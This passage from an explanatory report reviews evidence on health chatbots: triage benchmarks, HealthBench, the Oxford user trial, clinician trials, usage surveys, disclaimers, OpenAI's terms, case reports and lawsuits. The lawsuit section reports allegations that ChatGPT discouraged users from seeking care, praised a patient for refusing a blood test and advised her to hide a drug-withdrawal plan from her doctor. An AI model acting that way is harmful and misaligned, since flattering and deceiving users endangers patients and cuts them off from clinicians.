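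Mental health results are less reassuring. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, a September test, ChatGPT under-triaged the case in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 16% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 22%. When a case called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 answers and Doubao in 4 of 30. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot how confident it was in its triage. The chatbots expressed high confidence in 96% of the 1,665 available ratings. They did so for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so their stated confidence would not have helped a user spot the dangerous answers.

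Real hospital records are harder to assess than cases written for a test. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the urgency levels that seven models from 2025 gave 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, Greece, with the levels doctors had given them. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, matching the doctors' level for 61.7% of patients, while GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure. Some of the disagreement may reflect doctors' errors, because the models were compared with the doctors' judgment at the time, not with what later proved to be wrong with the patient.

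### HealthBench and what a developer's own test can show

OpenAI built HealthBench in 2025 to score free-text answers to health questions. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a user message for the model to answer. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it, and doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty if it describes something harmful. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes the conversations' seven themes, which include emergencies and handling uncertainty.

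A model's score for a conversation is its points divided by the maximum available. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language, without asking about other symptoms, earns 14 of 20 points, or 0.7. One that asks about other symptoms in plain language but never mentions an emergency still earns 0.5. Unless the doctors add a penalty for that omission, a model can give a dangerous answer and still have a respectable average score.

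An LLM grades the answers because doctors could not grade every one from every new model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI compared the original grader, GPT-4.1, with doctors and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. On the original benchmark, OpenAI scored its 2024 model GPT-4o at 32.0% and its 2025 model o3 at 59.8%.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, is deliberately difficult. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third of its examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. Answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals.

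By September 2026 the scores had risen a little further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 63.4% for that model, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4. A grader may prefer answers in the style of its own family of models, so the small gaps at the top deserve little weight.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared answers from several models with answers that doctors wrote to the same typical health conversations. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 answers in all. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the doctors, and judged that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context. This is evidence of benefit, since many people who ask a chatbot would not otherwise get a considered written answer from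 a doctor.

But the developer chose the conversations, recruited the doctors and decided what to publish. It also uses doctors' feedback to improve its models, so scores may rise partly because the models are trained towards the qualities the rubrics reward. HealthBench is good for comparing successive models on a fixed set of questions, but it can't show how often ChatGPT harms someone, because nobody in the benchmark reads the answer and acts on it.

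### When people use the chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that step in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

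Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

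They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and checked how often each model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
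| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

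In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on one unimportant term in a message or giving a British user the Australian emergency number.

Then participants had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some participants noticed a model's mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

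#### A headache after a night out

The University of Oxford (2026) described one scenario in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. The following exchange is invented, but each step matches something that happened in the trial.

In the written case, a young man has a sudden headache, the worst of his life, and a stiff neck. A model given all these details identifies a possible brain bleed and tells him to get emergency care, so a written-case test marks it correct. The participant playing the young man types that he has had a terrible headache since last night and that light hurts his eyes, and asks whether it could be a hangover. He leaves out the sudden onset and the stiff neck because he doesn't know they matter.

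The model replies that a hangover or migraine is likely and suggests rest, fluids and a dark room. It adds that a sudden, severe headache can occasionally mean bleeding and needs urgent attention. The researchers would count this conversation as one in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. But the participant, who had asked about a hangover, writes "migraine" and chooses to look after himself, even though bleeding was the correct answer and the model had mentioned it.

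In the trial itself, two participants described the same haemorrhage in very similar messages. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

Discussing the rerun of the Mount Sinai test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues defend plans such as "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as a reasonable first reply. Such a plan is safe only if the patient reads to the end, can take the measurement and acts on the result, but the Oxford participants often failed at simpler tasks.

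#### Limits of the Oxford trial

The participants were not ill but were paid £2.25 each to imagine symptoms that someone else had described. A person with a real headache might try harder, or panic. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would do any better with them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so its percentages can't be taken as the performance of today's chatbots.

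Medical knowledge alone may not close the gap, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 95% of written cases. A model that asked better questions might help more. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between what a patient first types and a finished written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close that gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper proposes checking whether a chatbot asks key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, and leaves a summary that a clinician can use.

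Simulated patients are cheaper than the people in such trials, so developers may want to use them instead. Bean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play the participants. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both better than the real participants. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose care for it, and did not predict whether people named the right condition. A company that tested its chatbot only this way would probably overestimate how safe it was.

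*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system with real patients in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study tests whether a system can work in a clinic, but finding out whether patients do better would require a larger trial with a comparison group.

### Trials with clinicians

The best evidence that LLMs can improve care comes from clinics where a professional stayed in charge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, an assistant built on GPT-4o, at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult checked clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious error that the clinician should review before going on.

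The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians, some of whom had the assistant, AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Both reductions are relative to the error rates in the group without it. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

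OpenAI worked with Penda on the study, so the results call for the same caution as those from HealthBench, although here clinicians were treating actual patients. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Even so, the finding that the tool caught errors across tens of thousands of ordinary visits is stronger evidence of benefit than any benchmark score.

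Randomised trials with written cases have given mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage a series of patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with their usual references, and took about two minutes longer per case. Bean and colleagues cite a study of diagnosis in which doctors with an LLM did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

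Professionals don't always catch the model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT's advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the rest. A patient at home is less likely to notice such an error. Success at Penda therefore doesn't carry over to a general-purpose chatbot that answers the public directly, and the failures in the Oxford trial are not a reason to withhold a well-designed assistant from clinicians.

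### Why accuracy does not decide device status

In *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026) tested the November 2025 free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 and Microsoft Copilot on 264 children's electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Three experienced paediatric cardiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

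ChatGPT recognised 48% of the clinically significant abnormalities and correctly cleared 77% of the normal recordings. Gemini recognised 80% but cleared only 37%. Of the 22 recordings with an urgent rhythm problem, ChatGPT flagged 13 as significant and Gemini flagged all 22. But Gemini also flagged 169 of the 242 non-urgent recordings, so its flags did little to distinguish urgent recordings from the rest.

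The researchers summarised this with likelihood ratios, which measure how far a result should change a doctor's estimate. ChatGPT's ratio for a positive result was 2.05. If a child has a 20% chance of an abnormality beforehand, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying them by 2.05 gives odds of about 0.51, or a probability of 34%, so the child is still more likely than not to be healthy after ChatGPT has called the tracing abnormal.

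These results show that the three chatbots are not reliable enough to read a child's ECG. A company that sold one of them for that purpose would be selling a medical device, however accurate the chatbot was, because device status depends on intended use.

The FDA considers accuracy later, if it reviews the device before sale. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that consumer health AI may need a similar review. Their results help explain why someone might want such a rule, but they don't show whether current law already requires this review. A company that had to supply the evidence would need more than a high score on written cases, because the patient with the headache could still have stayed in bed instead of seeking care, even after using a chatbot that scored well.

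## How people use chatbots for health, and what the companies tell them

By OpenAI's count in July 2026, more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. About three in ten American adults say they use AI for health information at least monthly. OpenAI's terms say that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment, but chatbots seldom repeat this when they answer. In a 2025 study, the newest models disclaimed medical expertise in about 1% of their answers to medical questions.

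### How many people ask

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) estimated that health care accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. A quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked about health care each week, and more than 40 million did so each day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published the same week, gave a weekly figure of 230 million for "health and wellness" questions, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) raised that figure to 300 million in July. OpenAI gets its figures by analysing conversations after removing details that identify the user.

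Neither announcement defines a health question, so the totals may include requests for exercise plans and low-salt recipes. They also include questions about insurance, but these account for just under two million messages a week, a tiny part of a total that OpenAI puts in the billions.

Some of the January report's other figures are weaker than they look. OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm, and took this as a sign that people need answers when clinics are closed. But if clinics open only on weekdays, 73% of the week falls outside those hours, so questions spread evenly across the week would give about the same result. OpenAI also reports that people more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital send over 580,000 health messages a week, but its state-by-state counts for a whole month total only about 555,000.

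Surveys cover every company's chatbots, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to say. The nonprofit West Health (2026), which ran a survey with Gallup, calculated that the 25% who had used AI for health represented over 66 million Americans. That figure covers only the previous 30 days, according to PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that monthly use rose from 17% of adults in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. In an earlier poll, described in SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, KFF asked about the past year. Pew Research Center asked the broadest question in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*: whether people ever used chatbots for any of eight health reasons.

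| Survey | Dates | US adults surveyed | Use of AI for health | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and West Health | October–December 2025 | Over 5,500 | In the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF, first poll | February–March 2026 | 1,343 | In the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | May 2026 | 2,480 | At least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever, for any of eight reasons | 34% |

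These results agree fairly well once their different time periods are considered, but two company surveys give much higher figures. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) reports a Harris Poll for a medical publisher that has its own AI search tool. OpenAI reported that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) described the survey behind OpenAI's report as a survey of ChatGPT users. If the three-in-five figure comes from that survey, it is weak evidence about US adults in general.

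Many more adults get health information from health care providers than from chatbots. In a Pew survey from October 2025, about 85% said they got it from providers at least sometimes, and about 20% said the same of chatbots, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

### What people ask for

Device law treats a general explanation of bladder infections differently from a judgement about one woman's symptoms, but OpenAI's totals combine the two. The Pew survey comes closest to separating them. It found that 25% of US adults, or about three-quarters of those who use chatbots for health, had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% of adults had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor.

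Other uses were closer to looking something up. Pew found that 22% of adults had sought information about treatments, 22% had asked about a diagnosis a doctor had given them, and 20% had wanted help with laboratory results. Most users gave several reasons, so these groups overlap.

The survey does not show how often people asked each kind of question or what the chatbot replied. Someone looking for the cause of a symptom might get a list of possibilities or a single diagnosis, and the FDA treats those two outputs differently. The 25% is therefore the share of people who have sought something like a diagnosis, not the share who received device-like output.

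Most people seem to use chatbots alongside a doctor. Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 59% had sought guidance before an appointment and 56% after one, according to EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist*. But 27% had turned to AI because they did not want to pay for a visit. A wrong answer is more dangerous for this group because they may never see a professional who could correct it.

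Many people also ask on behalf of someone else. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's health care, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A relative may know less about the symptoms than the patient, which could worsen the problem of incomplete questions seen in the Oxford trial.

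Users are mostly satisfied. In the Pew survey, 47% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who use it less often or never. But patients may find an answer helpful even when it wrongly reassures them, and the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt users' confidence.

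OpenAI also monitors its answers for possible factual errors. In June 2026 it reported that the share of health answers with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. This suggests improvement, but the company did not publish the share itself. A fall from 1% to 0.29%, for example, would still leave 2.9 million flagged answers in every billion. Neither these figures nor the surveys show how many people chatbots have helped or harmed, because nobody followed up what happened to the patients.

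### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users could connect their medical records, Apple Health data and apps such as MyFitnessPal, then ask questions like "How's my cholesterol trending?" At first, users had to join a waiting list, and the product was unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI said the product would support medical care, not replace it, and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

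Earlier that week, OpenAI's report on health care had promoted a use that looks very much like diagnosis. It described how Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, used ChatGPT when her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed tiredness, but when Santoso entered the symptoms, ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother's blood pressure reading supported the warning. She went to hospital and later recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. ChatGPT may well have prevented something worse, but OpenAI should expect people who read such a story to bring ChatGPT their own symptoms.

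On 23 July, OpenAI began offering a redesigned version, Health in ChatGPT, to all US adults with an account. During early testing, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, so the company now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation if the user gives permission. For example, ChatGPT can consider a food allergy in the user's records when the user asks where to eat.

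The July announcement left out the sentence about diagnosis and treatment, though it did say that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace professional care. The sentence remains on OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. According to that page, ChatGPT can send unprompted updates when a new record arrives or when it detects a trend in a user's Apple Health data. A user can also select a laboratory result and get an explanation without typing anything. These features do more than answer questions, because the software selects which results to show the user.

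In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Harvard law and policy students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile criticised OpenAI's January wording. They thought OpenAI had plausibly chosen it to stay outside the definition of a medical device, and noted that the advertising mentioned no safeguards against self-diagnosis. They contrasted the product with Amazon Health AI, which they placed among chatbots with direct ties to a regulated insurer or health care provider. Such a tie may make it easier for users to reach a clinician, but it does not make the chatbot's first answer more accurate.

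### Doctors and the products for them

Surveys of clinicians seldom separate general-purpose chatbots from other AI. OpenAI's January report cites an American Medical Association finding that 66% of US physicians used AI for at least one task, such as drafting notes or billing codes, in 2024, up from 38% in 2023. Only 12% used AI to help with diagnosis, almost the same as the year before. These figures are now two years old and do not show how many doctors consult a general-purpose chatbot about a patient. The report also says that 46% of nurses use generative AI at work every week, but not how many use it for clinical decisions.

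OpenAI has separate products for health care, ChatGPT for Clinicians and, for organisations, ChatGPT for Healthcare. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced "improved clinical answers" and agents that can operate health care software.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set conditions for ChatGPT for Healthcare that closely resemble two of the FDA's criteria for non-device clinical decision support. Users must not have it analyse medical images or signals such as ECG waveforms, which corresponds to the first criterion. They must also check its information and use their own judgement rather than rely primarily on the output, which corresponds to the fourth. A separate contract, OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, says OpenAI is not liable for any diagnosis or treatment a patient receives.

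### Disclaimers in the answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou provide the most detailed evidence on disclaimers in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 LLMs each question three times.

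An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement like "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to see a doctor did not count.

| Year of model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

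Sharma and colleagues estimated that disclaimers fell by 8.1 percentage points a year, but they fitted that trend to only these four averages, the first of which comes from a single model. The 2024 average of 7.5% is also misleading because one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If 7.5% is a simple average of the nine models, the other eight gave one in only about 1% of their answers. Disclaimers did decline in OpenAI's models, but the overall pattern looks more like a sharp drop with one exception than a steady decline.

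Disclaimers were also rare in answers where a mistake could be most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, almost never included them in answers about drug safety.

The researchers also showed models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, and asked what each image meant. They reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their results for individual models do not support the 2025 figure. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very few, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four models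 would be about 10%.

Models that read the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Newer models were both more accurate and less likely to include a disclaimer, but developers may have changed the two separately, so the correlation does not show that greater accuracy led to fewer disclaimers. The researchers used the models through their programming interfaces, so they would have missed any warning that a company's app displays next to the conversation.

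The closest thing to an update is the 2026 mental health test by Flathers and colleagues, in which 11% of answers included a disclaimer. The test used different questions and models, so its result does not show that disclaimers are returning.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the situation is. Their study did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. People would probably soon stop reading a fixed sentence at the end of every answer. For someone with chest pain, "go to the emergency department now" is more useful than a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor.

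### Disclaimers in the terms of use

OpenAI says in its service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This disclaimer covers everything OpenAI offers, apparently including the products it promotes to hospitals for clinical work. Unlike a warning in an answer, the disclaimer is the same whether a user asks about a sore throat or a suspected stroke, and users see it only if they open the terms.

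OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note to clients, explained that people could still ask ChatGPT medical questions and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise described such terms as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift responsibility to users.

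OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are narrower. They now prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional's involvement, and they bar customers from implying that the AI holds professional credentials. They also require human review before anyone automates high-stakes medical actions. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions clearer requirements for high-stakes uses but not, specifically, the new wording on licensed advice.

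The new wording makes it clearer that a patient who asks about her own symptoms is not breaking the rules. It also treats the same answer differently depending on who provides it. A start-up that used OpenAI's model to build the bladder-infection app, with no clinician involved, would probably violate the policy if the app told the woman to take nitrofurantoin for five days. If ChatGPT gave her the same answer directly, nobody would violate the policy, because it applies to OpenAI's customers and not to OpenAI.

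## Case reports and lawsuits over harm

Doctors have published a few cases of patients who fell ill after using a chatbot, and in 2026 several people sued OpenAI over injuries and deaths that they blame on ChatGPT's medical advice. Unlike benchmarks and surveys, these accounts record the outcomes for real people. But there are few of them, and most of the detail comes from one side of a lawsuit.

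### The bromide case

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) traced his symptoms to bromism, or bromide poisoning. Many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide salts in the early 20th century, when bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions.

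The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after going home.

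The evidence that bromide made the patient ill is very strong, because his blood bromide level was extreme, his symptoms were typical and he recovered once he stopped taking it. The evidence about ChatGPT's part is much weaker. The clinicians never saw the conversation and inferred only from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, but they thought the answer probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning.

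They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it can't show whether he told ChatGPT that he meant to eat the substitute, or whether he ignored a warning.

In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a request for comment by pointing to the terms that rule out diagnosis and treatment. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the company also said its safety teams were training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

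This well-known case is a poor example of device-like output, and device regulation might not have covered ChatGPT's answer. A list of chemicals that can replace chloride is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, and it could be correct for someone making a cleaning product. If the man's account is right, ChatGPT's mistake was to answer without finding out what the substitute was for.

### Other published cases

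Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They cautioned that it is unclear how many such cases are new illnesses and how many are existing illnesses that got worse. The order of events is not enough to tell these apart, because someone who is becoming unwell may start spending more time with a chatbot.

Single cases of benefit have the same weakness. OpenAI's account of Ayrin Santoso, whose mother went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, does not show what the family would have done without it. Publication is also selective. A company that promotes its product for health has reason to publicise such a success, while a doctor whose patient arrives with a correct suggestion from a chatbot has little reason to write a case report.

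### Private suits against OpenAI

Three lawsuits from 2026 concern medical advice to adults. News coverage from around the time of filing reports no rulings, so its accounts of what ChatGPT told the plaintiffs are mostly allegations.

#### A pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 22 July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He had spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. FindLaw quotes a message telling him that his "recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future".

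Winters then nearly died from a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. He makes eight claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law. He also alleges that OpenAI practised medicine without authorisation and exploited his religious beliefs to keep him using ChatGPT.

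OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

Winters gives two explanations of how the advice hurt him. He says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and that ChatGPT attributed them to something else, which would mean it delayed treatment for a clot he already had. But one of his doctors allegedly thought that lying in the recliner caused the embolism, which would mean the advice helped to create the clot. Both could be true if small clots came before the large one. A court would need medical evidence of when the first clot formed to distinguish the two.

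#### Stopping an epilepsy drug

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, had taken lamotrigine for years to control her epilepsy. In January 2026, after Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using, produced a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, starting on 16 January (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). They also say in the complaint that no doctor had recommended this (KIRO 7, *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication*, 2026).

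Wan had seizures as she reduced the dose, and ChatGPT allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery. Before an appointment on 29 January, it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for declining. She died on about 12 February, two days after the original schedule would have ended.

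The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, compared with a laboratory range of 3 to 14. That result fits her parents' account that she had stopped or nearly stopped the drug. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of SUDEP, but it also occurs in people who take their medication, so the result does not prove that stopping the drug killed her.

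Stopping the drug at all, and without a doctor's supervision, may have been more dangerous than the length of the schedule. The drug's US label, which EconoTimes cites, advises reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, generally by about half each week. A 25-day plan is slower than that, although ChatGPT allegedly sped it up later. But the label's timetable is meant for patients who have good reason to stop the drug and are supervised by a doctor. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT helped Wan give up the medicine that controlled her seizures, then discouraged her from telling the person most likely to stop her.

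Beyond the complaint, the New York Times reported on chat logs in which Wan raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. A test that graded each reply separately would therefore have found some safe answers in a conversation that was dangerous overall. The Chinese mental health test described earlier found a similar problem.

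Wan's parents make eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported. They want damages and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT's safeguards for medical advice. Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. OpenAI says it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after her death.

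A plan that sets one patient's daily dose of a named drug is clearly like the output of a medical device. It closely resembles the output of the insulin-dose program that the FDA considers a device.

#### A mental health crisis

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting the chatbot. He claims that OpenAI violated California law by giving unlicensed medical advice.

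Causation will probably be harder to establish here than in the bromide case. Rosenthal was already seeking help for his mental health, which might have worsened anyway. Records of which drugs he took, at what doses and when, would be better evidence than the fact that the crisis followed the conversations.

#### OpenAI's defence

An earlier suit concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents allege that he had followed ChatGPT's medical advice after it had encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for months (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses in sensitive situations (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting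 ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

Winters and Wan both used GPT-4o, so their cases provide little evidence about the models that replaced it. But withdrawing a model does not answer the claim that it was unsafe while people were using it. OpenAI has also weakened the statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor by publicising a case in which ChatGPT recognised a possible stroke.

### Chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors

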